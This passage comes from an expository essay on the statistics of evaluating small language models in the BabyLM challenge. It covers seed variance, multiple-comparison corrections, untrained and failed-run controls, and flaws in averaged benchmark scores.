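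BLiMP's clusters are much bigger. Suppose a model's accuracies on the 67 paradigms have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible because the first models' scores ranged from 1% to nearly 100%. The standard error of the model's average is then 20/√67, or 2.4 points, almost fourteen times the naive figure.

When two models are compared, the uncertainty in A's average lead depends on how much that lead varies between paradigms. If the lead has a standard deviation of 5 points, its average has a standard error of 0.6, so an average lead of 0.7 could easily arise by chance. This calculation is right for a claim about English grammar in general, because the paradigms then represent many constructions that BLiMP leaves out. If the claim covers only these 67 paradigms, the variation between them is not a source of error.

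Items can also depend on each other in the opposite direction. Bylinina, who started some of her models with word vectors derived from pictures, tested them on 7,416 items about the visual properties of things. The items come in mirrored pairs. In one item, the model should prefer "A cucumber is green" to "A dune is green", and the paired item reverses which noun is correct. In one run, the models with pictures gained 5.1 points when the correct noun had a picture vector and lost 4.9 points when the wrong noun had one, because they favoured nouns with picture vectors. When Bylinina scored the two mirrored items together, this preference cancelled out, leaving a difference of 0.1 points.

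A mixed-effects model can handle several kinds of dependence at once. For these tests it might look like this:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × method + paradigm + (paradigm × method) + pair + run

The researcher wants to estimate b₁, the average advantage of one method over the other. The paradigm terms allow both difficulty and the size of the advantage to vary between constructions. The pair term accounts for pairs that are hard for every model, and the run term accounts for random seeds that produce better or worse models. The regression estimates how widely each of these varies and adjusts the uncertainty about b₁ to match. Without the run term, the regression would treat ten runs of each method as 1.34 million separate answers, and almost any gap would seem significant.

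If the claim is only about these 67 paradigms, a simpler option is to reduce each run to a single BLiMP score and compare the two sets of ten scores with a t-test.

### EWoK's error bar

The error bar is much wider on EWoK because the test is shorter. BabyLM's fast version, which Alves and Vicente used, has 1,100 items with two options each. Near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,100), or 1.5 points, so a model that guesses would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time.

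The original EWoK dataset has 4,374 items, which would narrow the interval to about 1.5 points either way. But the BabyLM organisers have removed items containing rare words, so the interval for their full version should be wider. The models trained under the current limit on passes all score well within both intervals, while GPT-BERT's two scores from 2024 are outside both. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 970 independent questions, so the fast version is large enough to detect a gap of that size but not a much smaller one.

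Alves and Vicente's scores varied less between seeds than guessing would predict. Their intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, about half the 1.5 points expected from independent coin tosses. The runs may share biases and so get the same items right. EWoK's mirrored design could also reduce the variation, because a model that favours the same context for both targets scores exactly 50%. Ten runs that all score close to 50% therefore show that the models do no better than guessing, but not that they are guessing.

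### Which differences survive retraining

Alves and Vicente tested whether Kolmogorov–Arnold networks could replace the feed-forward layers in a transformer. These layers normally apply one fixed curve to each number passing through them, while a Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns the curves. The table compares two versions of these networks, Chebyshev and GR-KAN, with the ordinary layer (MLP) and SwiGLU, a variant common in large models. All four models have about 13.8 million parameters. Each score is an average over ten seeds with its 95% interval, and a lower validation loss means better prediction of unseen text.

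| Layer | Validation loss | BLiMP | Supplement | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.03 ± 0.43 | 54.11 ± 0.51 | 50.21 ± 0.51 |
| Chebyshev | 3.781 | 62.77 ± 0.37 | 53.95 ± 0.36 | 49.73 ± 0.47 |
| GR-KAN | 3.800 | 63.13 ± 0.28 | 54.02 ± 0.39 | 50.36 ± 0.52 |
| MLP | 3.820 | 62.44 ± 0.40 | 54.42 ± 0.33 | 49.77 ± 0.55 |

GR-KAN's 0.69-point lead over the MLP on BLiMP is the only lead that remains significant after correcting for three comparisons. Even so, a researcher who trained each model only once would see the MLP ahead about one time in six.

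On the BLiMP Supplement, GR-KAN scores 0.40 points below the MLP. Seed variation alone could produce that deficit, so it is not good evidence that GR-KAN is worse there. But seed variation can't easily explain the difference between this deficit and GR-KAN's 0.69-point lead on BLiMP, so that lead probably doesn't extend to the Supplement.

Alves and Vicente call the four architectures "benchmark-equivalent" but acknowledge that they did not formally test for equivalence. With ten runs, they would miss a real half-point difference more often than they would find it, so Chebyshev's 0.32-point lead over the MLP could be real.

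Validation loss separated the same runs far more cleanly, with every difference in that column significant at p < 10⁻¹⁰. But the order doesn't match the order on BLiMP, so this precision doesn't show that validation loss measures what the researcher is interested in.

Few of the apparent effects in Bylinina's results lasted when the models were trained again. She first compared nine models that had picture vectors, covering three vocabulary sizes and three image encoders, with models that had none. Scores on COMPS, which tests knowledge of the properties of things, rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.30 points on average. The comparisons shared three baselines, each trained once and used three times, so one baseline that scored low by chance could have made three models look better. The nine rises are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent results, which would all be rises only once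 in 512 times if rises and falls were equally likely.

She then trained one of the nine models and its baseline with three seeds each. The model beat its baseline on COMPS by 1.46, 1.05 and 0.77 points. On BLiMP, the Supplement, EWoK and entity tracking, it scored higher than the baseline with some seeds and lower with others.

A difference with the same sign in all three seeds is weak evidence on its own, because this happens by chance a quarter of the time and there were five tests in which it could occur. The COMPS result is more believable because the gains were similar in size and pictures ought to help with facts such as the colour of a banana. The sign changes on the other tests do not prove that the pictures had no effect there. If two runs typically differ by 0.85 points, a real half-point gain on BLiMP would change sign between seeds in about 60% of three-seed experiments.

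Three seeds can be enough when the differences are large and each average covers many models. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) studied how models learn action nominals, phrases like "John's destruction of the city" that express an event as a noun, in *From Parallels to Divergence*. They converted BabyLM's text into 96 artificial languages with different grammars and trained GPT-2 on each with three seeds. They tested the models on 100 minimal pairs for each of 34 phenomena. In languages with subject-verb-object order, average accuracy was 94.1% if a suffix marked the object and 89.3% if it marked the subject of a transitive verb.

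Each of these averages covers 48 models from 16 languages. The main tables don't give the spread between seeds, but even a standard deviation of 3 points would give a standard error of only 0.6 points on the difference, so variation between seeds can't explain a gap of 4.8 points. The study's smaller differences are less certain. For example, changing the verb form in subordinate clauses moved the average from 92.2% to 91.2% in one group of languages, with 24 models in each average.

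### Similar scores from different answers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of repeated runs. It extends the Pythia models to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, where the training loss had suddenly spiked, so a researcher who trained only one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of drawing conclusions from an outlier.

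The runs agreed much less about individual items. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. κ settled at about 0.5. For two models that each score 70% on a test with two options, that means disagreeing on 21% of the items. This is the same rate as in the McNemar example above, so two runs of a single method could easily produce those 14,070 disagreements. If one run were right on a few hundred more of them than the other, the difference would look highly significant, even though the runs differed only in their seed.

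*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracks how this disagreement develops by comparing the next-token probabilities of five runs at each model size. The runs grew more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each word is, then moved apart until about step 2,000, while they learned to use context. After that, runs of the larger models slowly converged again, but runs of the smallest ended training about as different from each other as they had begun. Every model's predictions kept improving throughout. The pattern was broadly the same on BLiMP's pairs.

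Step 2,000 corresponds to about 4 billion tokens. BabyLM's exposure limit is 1 billion words, so its models may stop training while runs with different seeds are still diverging. This is only a guess, since BabyLM models usually train on much smaller batches and so take more steps over the same text.

The runs differed most on rare words and on content words such as nouns and verbs. Tests that depend on these, like COMPS and EWoK, may therefore be more sensitive to the seed than tests of agreement. Benchmarks for larger models also differ in how sensitive they are to the seed. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) used the 410-million-parameter runs and found more variation between seeds on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge than on the other tests they examined. The standard deviation between seeds on one test is thus a poor estimate of the standard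 deviation on another.

### Other ways to find a false difference

A researcher may be tempted to look through BLiMP's 67 paradigms for the ones where a new method helps. If the method makes no difference and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, about three paradigms will show a significant effect on average. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one significant effect is 97%.

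The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00075. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/67, the next with 0.05/66 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects, which suits an exploratory search. But with three runs per method, a gap would have to be about nine times its standard error to pass Bonferroni on 67 paradigms, so naming a few paradigms in advance is better.

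Leaderboards have the same problem, since ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed published scores for nine large models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, accounting only for sampling error. After a Holm correction, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, including a 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

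Reporting only a method's best run can also create a gap. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the best of five runs will on average score 0.7 points above the method's mean. Comparing that run with a single baseline run would produce the entire gap in the BLiMP example even if the methods were equally good. Picking the checkpoint with the highest test score has a similar but usually smaller effect, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting every run and choosing the checkpoint by a fixed rule, such as the last one or the one with the lowest loss on held-out text.

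Unequal tuning is harder to notice. Suppose a team tries 20 settings for its own method and uses the baseline's defaults. Even if the settings make no difference, the best of the 20 runs should score about 1.1 points above the mean. If the settings do matter, the advantage will be greater. The choice of baseline also matters. In an earlier experiment by Alves and Vicente, the Chebyshev layer matched the ordinary MLP on validation loss. That would have looked promising if they hadn't also trained SwiGLU, which did better than both.

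Training methods A and B with the same seed, say 42, doesn't rule out the seed as an explanation for the difference between them. The same seed produces different starting weights in networks of different shapes, and small changes early in training can grow. Some designs do create real pairs, like the twins in the fleeting-memory study, which started from identical weights.

Pairing runs helps only to the extent that the paired scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a half-point difference takes about 12 runs per method instead of 23. With no correlation, a paired t-test is still valid but slightly less sensitive than an unpaired one. Alves and Vicente used the same ten seeds for all four architectures, treated the runs as independent in their main analysis and suggested a paired test as a check. The distinction between main analysis and check matters because a researcher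 who tries both tests and reports the more favourable one has added another comparison.

Finally, several tests of one run can share errors, so they are not independent confirmations. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) shows this with two measures of how hard an image is for a neural network to classify. When both measures came from the same training run, their errors had a correlation of 0.28. Similarly, a seed that happens to produce a good language model may raise its scores on BLiMP, Zorro and the Supplement together. In that case, winning on all three tests in one run is weaker evidence than winning on one test in each of three runs.

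### Getting more from a few runs

Some tests are better than others at telling methods apart. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) propose measuring this by the ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores on a test, and the noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints. They divide both by the average score so that tests on different scales are comparable. Tests with a higher ratio were more likely to rank training corpora in the same order for small models as for larger ones. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well.

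A rough signal-to-noise ratio for the BabyLM results is the range of scores across architectures divided by the standard deviation across seeds. In the wider set of architectures that Alves and Vicente tried, BLiMP scores ranged from about 59% to 63%, nearly seven times the seed standard deviation. Among the four architectures in the table, the range is barely larger than the standard deviation on BLiMP and slightly smaller than it on EWoK. BLiMP can therefore distinguish a poor architecture from a good one with a run or two of each, but it can't rank the good ones without many runs, and EWoK can't rank these models at all.

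Heineman and colleagues used checkpoints to measure noise because they require no extra training runs. They also trained one-billion-parameter models repeatedly, varying the starting weights or the order of the data. The tests that fluctuated more over the last checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. BabyLM entrants already have to save checkpoints for the age-of-acquisition score, so even a team with one run can find out which tests are noisy.

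The two kinds of variation can still differ in size. If the learning rate falls to almost zero by the end of training, as it often does, the last checkpoints are nearly identical and their scores will vary much less than scores across seeds. Averaging over the last checkpoints, which Heineman and colleagues also recommend, removes some noise from a run's score, but the average still comes from only one run.

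They also suggest dropping noisy subtasks and replacing accuracy with a continuous measure. For minimal pairs, a researcher could average the difference in log-probability between the two sentences, so that a pair decided by 0.01 no longer counts as much as one decided by 3.0. This should be less noisy, but it measures something different from accuracy. A model could raise its average by becoming more certain about easy agreement pairs while still getting every island pair wrong, so it makes sense to report both measures.

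Li and Ni recommend deciding before the analysis which settings to average over and which to keep apart. Seeds can be averaged over because they are interchangeable, but settings that are part of the claim should be kept apart. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt had no solved examples and trailed by 16.6 when it had two. Averaging the two results gives Qwen a 6.4-point lead and hides the reversal. In BabyLM, the corpus size and the scoring method are also part of the claim.

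### What a small laboratory can afford

Repeated training takes little computing power at the smallest scale. Alves and Vicente ran all 61 of their BabyLM trainings on a single Apple M4 Pro, a laptop and desktop chip. A laboratory that can do only ten runs would do better to train two methods five times each than ten variants once each. If the ten variants were equally good, random seeds alone would produce a gap of about 1.8 points between the best and the worst, and the winner would probably lose its lead on retraining.

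A reasonable minimum for a claim about methods would be:

1. Before training, name the test that will decide the claim and the rule for choosing a checkpoint.
2. Train the new method and a strong baseline at least five times each, with the same effort spent on tuning.
3. Publish the score of every run, the standard deviation, the number of test items and a 95% interval for the difference between the methods.
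4. Say how many comparisons were made, and correct for all of them.
5. Release the answers to individual items from every run, so that others can run paired and clustered tests.

Chandrahas's free software library covers most of the calculations, including McNemar's test, Holm's correction and clustered intervals, and works from a table of item scores.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the estimate is 0.6 points, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.7. Pooling the estimates from all the methods in a study gives a more precise figure, if the methods' scores vary by similar amounts between runs.

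With five runs of each model and a standard deviation of 0.6, the interval for a half-point lead like RecursiveGPT's would run from about −0.4 to 1.4 points. That would rule out a large disadvantage but leave open whether there is any advantage. A team that can do only one run can still publish its score and release the model, as long as it claims the result only for that model.

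## Untrained models, failed runs and averaged scores

Researchers need a control model to find out how much of a score a model could get without the ability being tested. The control can be an untrained model, a model from a failed training run or a very simple model, scored on the same test. Repeated training runs can't replace it, because they show only how much a score varies by chance.

A test needs an untrained model as a control because a model that has learned nothing may still beat chance by favoring short answers or common words. An untrained model has random weights but the same tokenizer, architecture and scoring software as a trained one, so its score must come from those or from the test items. BabyLM's entity-tracking test has five options, which puts chance at 20%, but one untrained model scored 41.7%. A trained model with the same score would be far above chance but would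 show no gain from training.

### A failed run with the best average

Edman and Fraser had two controls in *Mask and You Shall Receive*, one of them by accident. While preparing for the 2025 BabyLM Challenge, they trained a model with too small a batch for its learning rate. Its training loss shot up and never recovered. They evaluated it anyway, together with an untrained model. The table compares both with two GPT-BERT baselines and with the team's AMLM hard decay model, which won the 10-million-word track's prize for language tasks:

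| Test | Untrained | Failed run | Prize-winning entry | Causal baseline | Masked baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 48.8 | 59.0 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 70.4 |
| BLiMP Supplement | 42.3 | 51.7 | 59.2 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| EWoK | 50.0 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| Entity tracking | 41.7 | 41.3 | 44.2 | 34.6 | 40.1 |
| Adjective nominalisation | 77.4 | 78.1 | 22.3 | 59.2 | 2.7 |
| Past tense | −16.2 | −12.1 | 6.2 | 12.9 | 28.7 |
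| COMPS | 50.0 | 82.2 | 54.2 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| Reading | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Age of acquisition | 0.0 | 34.2 | −0.9 | −3.9 | 0.3 |
| (Super)GLUE | 62.1 | 57.7 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| **Average** | **36.2** | **45.4** | **38.3** | **41.2** | **38.2** |

The failed run has the best average by more than four points, although it is 12 points behind the prize-winning entry on BLiMP.

Edman and Fraser conclude that BLiMP and GLUE can be trusted because both controls do badly on them. That seems right for BLiMP but a little overstated for GLUE, where the untrained model comes within three points of the causal baseline. The extra training on each GLUE task evidently accounts for most of the score. Edman and Fraser tested only one control of each kind, so another seed could change the exact figures.

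### Where the controls' scores could come from

The entity-tracking result has the best-supported explanation because the result matches the score that Bylinina traced to the length and frequency of the answers. The prize-winning entry scores 24 points above nominal chance but only 2.5 points above the untrained model.

On reading times, the untrained model scores 5.7 and the trained ones 5.9 to 6.7. Nobody has shown why the gap is so small, but word splitting could explain it. An untrained model gives every token about the same surprisal, so a word's summed surprisal mostly reflects how many tokens it has. The tokenizer splits long and rare words into more tokens, and people read such words slowly. The regression already includes length and frequency, but token count could still improve its predictions if length and frequency have nonlinear effects on reading time.

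One of Meyer's results fits this idea. His causal model, which has no fixed tokenizer, had the lowest reading score of his four 100-million-word models. It adds up the probabilities of all the ways to split a word, so its surprisals don't depend on a token count. The model also differs from the other three in other respects, so this result is only suggestive. Adding each word's token count to the baseline predictors would test the idea directly, by showing how much of the untrained model's 5.7 is left.

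The failed run's scores of 82.2 on COMPS and 56.0 on EWoK are harder to explain, since the untrained model scores exactly 50 on both. Ties may be the cause. A network that has collapsed in training often gives nearly the same output whatever the input. EWoK compares the same sentence after two contexts, and COMPS can compare the same property after two concepts, so a model whose output didn't depend on context would give both options the same score. If the software still resolved ties in favour of the first option, as it did on EWoK in 2024, it could have marked them as correct.

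Charpentier and colleagues report that the organisers fixed that fault and then rewrote the software from scratch for 2025. The fault may therefore not have returned. Ties would explain why the failed run did well on these two tests but not on BLiMP, where the two sentences usually contain different words. But this explanation would require about 64% of the COMPS items to be ties, if the model guessed on the rest. The model could instead have had a fixed preference that happened to match the answers. Counting the ties or swapping the order of the options would distinguish the two explanations.

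### Invented words

The adjective nominalisation and past tense tasks use invented (nonce) words. The past tense of "veed" could be "veeded", "ved" or "vode", and the noun from "cormasive" could be "cormasiveness" or "cormasivity". There is no correct answer, so the score is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the probability the model gives each form and how often people preferred it.

These scores vary widely for little apparent reason. Edman and Fraser trained six versions of their masked model, with three runs of each. Average BLiMP scores stayed between 69.7 and 71.4, but nominalisation scores ranged from 0.0 to 35.3. With another corpus, enlarging the vocabulary from 16,000 to 40,000 tokens lowered one model's nominalisation score from 50 to 11. The paper also lists the prize-winning entry's score as 34.0 in one table and 22.3 in another.

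A method that helped with nominalisation didn't help with the past-tense task, and the researchers suggest that two further problems with that task may explain why. It offers more options, so people agree less, and some invented verbs become real words in the past tense, as when "scor" becomes "scored".

An untrained model can score 77 on nominalisation, perhaps because of its tokenizer. Such a model tends to give a higher probability to the form with fewer tokens. Tokenizers turn common letter sequences into single tokens, so "wugability" may need fewer tokens than "wugableness". If people also prefer the more familiar ending, the model's choices would match theirs. That information would have come from the tokenizer, which was built from the training text. Researchers could test this conjecture by giving the untrained model a tokenizer that splits every word into letters.

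### The order in which models learn words

The age-of-acquisition software estimates when a model learned a word by fitting an S-shaped curve to the word's surprisal at successive checkpoints. It leaves out any word whose curve fails certain conditions, then correlates the remaining estimates with the ages at which children learn the words.

*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* reports that only one to five words remained after this step. The paper covers a small model trained on conversations with children and six fine-tuned versions of it. Three of these seven models scored 0, and the other four scored between −76.6 and −80.1.

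Correlations based on so few words are nearly meaningless. Even if the two sets of ages were unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation would be above 0.8 or below −0.8 41% of the time with three words, 20% with four and 10% with five.

The failed run's score of 34.2 may have a similar cause, but the number of words used to compute it isn't published. A jump in loss would distort many of the curves. The model may also have learned little beyond word frequency, which could lead it to learn words in an order somewhat like a child's.

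### How one task can decide an average

The overall score gives every task the same weight, but a task's influence on the ranking also depends on how much its scores vary. In this invented example, three models take the same three tests, and then the age-of-acquisition score is computed again from different words:

| Model | BLiMP | Reading | Age of acquisition | Average | Age of acquisition, again | New average |
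|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 8 | 0 | 27.7 | 40 | 41.0 |
| B | 70 | 6 | 30 | 35.3 | 0 | 25.3 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 50 | 38.3 | −20 | 15.0 |

Model A is best at grammar and reading but comes last on the first average. The second average reverses the order, although the models are the same.

If scores on the tasks are uncorrelated, each task's share of the variance in the average is its own variance divided by the sum of all the variances. With standard deviations of 3 points on BLiMP, 1 on reading and 25 on age of acquisition, for example, age of acquisition accounts for 625/635 of the variance, or 98%. An accuracy of 70%, a correlation of 0.30 and a 6% gain in explained variance are averaged as 70, 30 and 6 out of 100, but a one-point difference means something different in each.

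An accuracy test can also dominate an average. In the five-test comparison by Gülbahar and colleagues, the three models trained on 10 million words average 52.1, 54.4 and 56.0. Without entity tracking, their averages are all between 58.9 and 59.3, and the order changes. Entity tracking, the test on which an untrained model does so well, therefore produces nearly all of the apparent difference.

*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) averaged scores from three parts and had the same problem. The third-placed system scored lower than every system ranked fifth to ninth on two of the parts. On the part with the widest spread of scores, it scored 75.5 and those five systems scored between 52.7 and 58.7. Missing results counted as zero, so the winner of the cognitive modelling prize came 17th overall.

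### The 2025 human-likeness ranking

Charpentier and colleagues added the reading, age-of-acquisition and nonce-word tasks to compare models with human readers and learners, and to cover abilities that BLiMP leaves out. It is also harder to tune a model for a broad set of tests than for a single one. They gave separate prizes for language tasks and human-likeness, so a model could win one without doing well on the other.

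The human-likeness scores match a plain average of four task scores: two nonce-word tasks, reading, and age of acquisition. Among the five models in the first table, reading scores differ by only one point, which changes the average by a quarter of a point. Scores on nominalisation, one of the nonce-word tasks, differ by 75 points, which changes it by 19. Reading, the only one of the four that measures how people process text, therefore has almost no effect on the ranking.

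By the same formula, the untrained model scores 16.7, twice the prize-winning entry's 8.4. MoEP won the 10-million-word track's human-likeness prize with 31.5, which the organisers attributed to especially high age-of-acquisition scores. MoEP may have deserved to win, but its score alone isn't enough to establish that. Results also depend heavily on the scoring method. The masked GPT-BERT baseline scored 9.5 when it used the context on both sides of a word and 18.9 when the software scored the same model from left to right.

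The official results seem to include the failed run. They list a model called AMLM-Hard among the best in its track, with 26.7 for human-likeness and 58.0 for language tasks, which are exactly the failed run's averages. Based on the individual scores in *Mask and You Shall Receive*, the properly trained AMLM-Hard should have averaged about 10 and 57. If the listing is the failed run, a collapsed model tied with MoEP for the highest combined score in the track.

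The organisers say the new tests let them conclude more confidently that successful methods also produce better cognitive models of language processing. The controls give little support to that conclusion, at least for the 10-million-word track.

Hidden tasks can't prevent this kind of error. Past tense, COMPS and age of acquisition were the hidden tasks in 2025, and teams received them two weeks before the deadline. The late release stops teams from tuning their models to a test, but leaves them little time to find out that the test is faulty. The failed run's largest leads over the prize-winning entry were on nominalisation and two of the hidden tasks, age of acquisition and COMPS. The organisers could run an untrained model on the hidden tasks before releasing them.

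### What changed in 2026

The 2026 evaluation drops both nonce-word tasks, adds Global PIQA and keeps age of acquisition. The rule that sets the age-of-acquisition score to zero when there are too few usable words or the p-value is above 0.1 seems to be new, since the 2025 scores of 0.3 and −0.9 would very likely have been set to zero under it. The rule would also turn the four scores near −80 into zeros if they came from five words or fewer.

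These changes partly solve the problem. On the eight remaining tasks from the first table, the failed run would average 48.6 and the prize-winning entry 44.4. If both age-of-acquisition scores became zero, the failed run would average 44.3 and the prize-winning entry 44.5. The failed run would still beat both baselines, mostly because of COMPS.

The age-of-acquisition score can still change a model's rank. In the September 2026 snapshot that Yang and colleagues reproduce, most of the leading entries to the 10-million-word track score zero on it. BabySteps had the best average on the seven language tasks but came eighth of the ten models listed because its average for reading and age of acquisition was −3.72. If the software scores the regression on the data it was fitted to, the reading score can't be negative, so the age-of-acquisition score must have been negative. Had that correlation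 narrowly missed the p-value threshold, it would have been scored as zero, and BabySteps would have come fourth or higher.

Global PIQA, the new hidden task, adds mostly noise at this scale. The ten models score between 36.1 and 40.7, while guessing would score 37.5 with a standard error of about 3.3 points. Yang and colleagues' leading model beats its predecessor by 0.22 points overall, even though both of its BLiMP scores fell. About three-quarters of that gain comes from a net three more correct answers on Global PIQA.

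### Better ways to report the scores

One remedy is to rescale each score so that the control gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − control) / (100 − control)

After rescaling, the prize-winning entry's 44.2 on entity tracking becomes 30 if the control is nominal chance, but only 4 if it is the untrained model. Its BLiMP score becomes 44. Rescaling works badly when the control scores very high, as on nominalisation, where the entry would get −244. It also needs a maximum score, and reading has no known maximum. Rescaling against an untrained model wouldn't have revealed the problem with the failed run's COMPS score, because the untrained model scored 50 there.

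Another remedy is to give more weight to reliable tasks, meaning those on which scores differ more between training methods than between repeated runs of one method. This would reduce the influence of age of acquisition, and of EWoK at 10 million words. But if an untrained model gets 77 on nominalisation every time because of its tokenizer, that score is reliable without measuring anything the model learned. Tasks should therefore have to be reliable and also measure what a model learns from training.

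Averaging ranks instead of scores limits the effect of one extreme result, but the failed run still places second among the five models in the first table. Its average rank is 2.65, just behind the prize-winning entry's 2.60.

Averaging only BLiMP, its Supplement and GLUE gives a more sensible order. The untrained model gets 51.1, the failed run 56.1, and the prize-winning entry and the two baselines all get between 66.7 and 66.8. Choosing these three tests because they produce the expected order in this one comparison would be circular, so the organisers would need to choose them using other controls. Still, the near tie between the prize-winning entry and the baselines suggests that the 2025 averages exaggerated the differences between properly trained models.

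The safest option is to report each task's score separately. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* compares models trained on 10 million words of the BabyLM corpus with models trained on the same amount of Britannica, an encyclopedia. With one seed, the BabyLM model scored 7.1 points higher on BLiMP and 10.2 higher on the Supplement, but 22.3 lower on entity tracking. With another, the differences were 8.2, 11.4 and −17.0. Each difference has the same sign with both seeds, but their average changes from −1.7 to +0.9, so a single averaged score would rank Britannica higher with the first seed and BabyLM higher with the second.

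Meta's *Leaderboard*, for models trained on video and language from a child's point of view, gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds and labels baselines, reference models and an upper bound. BabyLM could do the same and add a row for an untrained model, which would require no training. Its organisers, Choshen and colleagues, invite proposals for evaluations that suit small models and still measure something meaningful.
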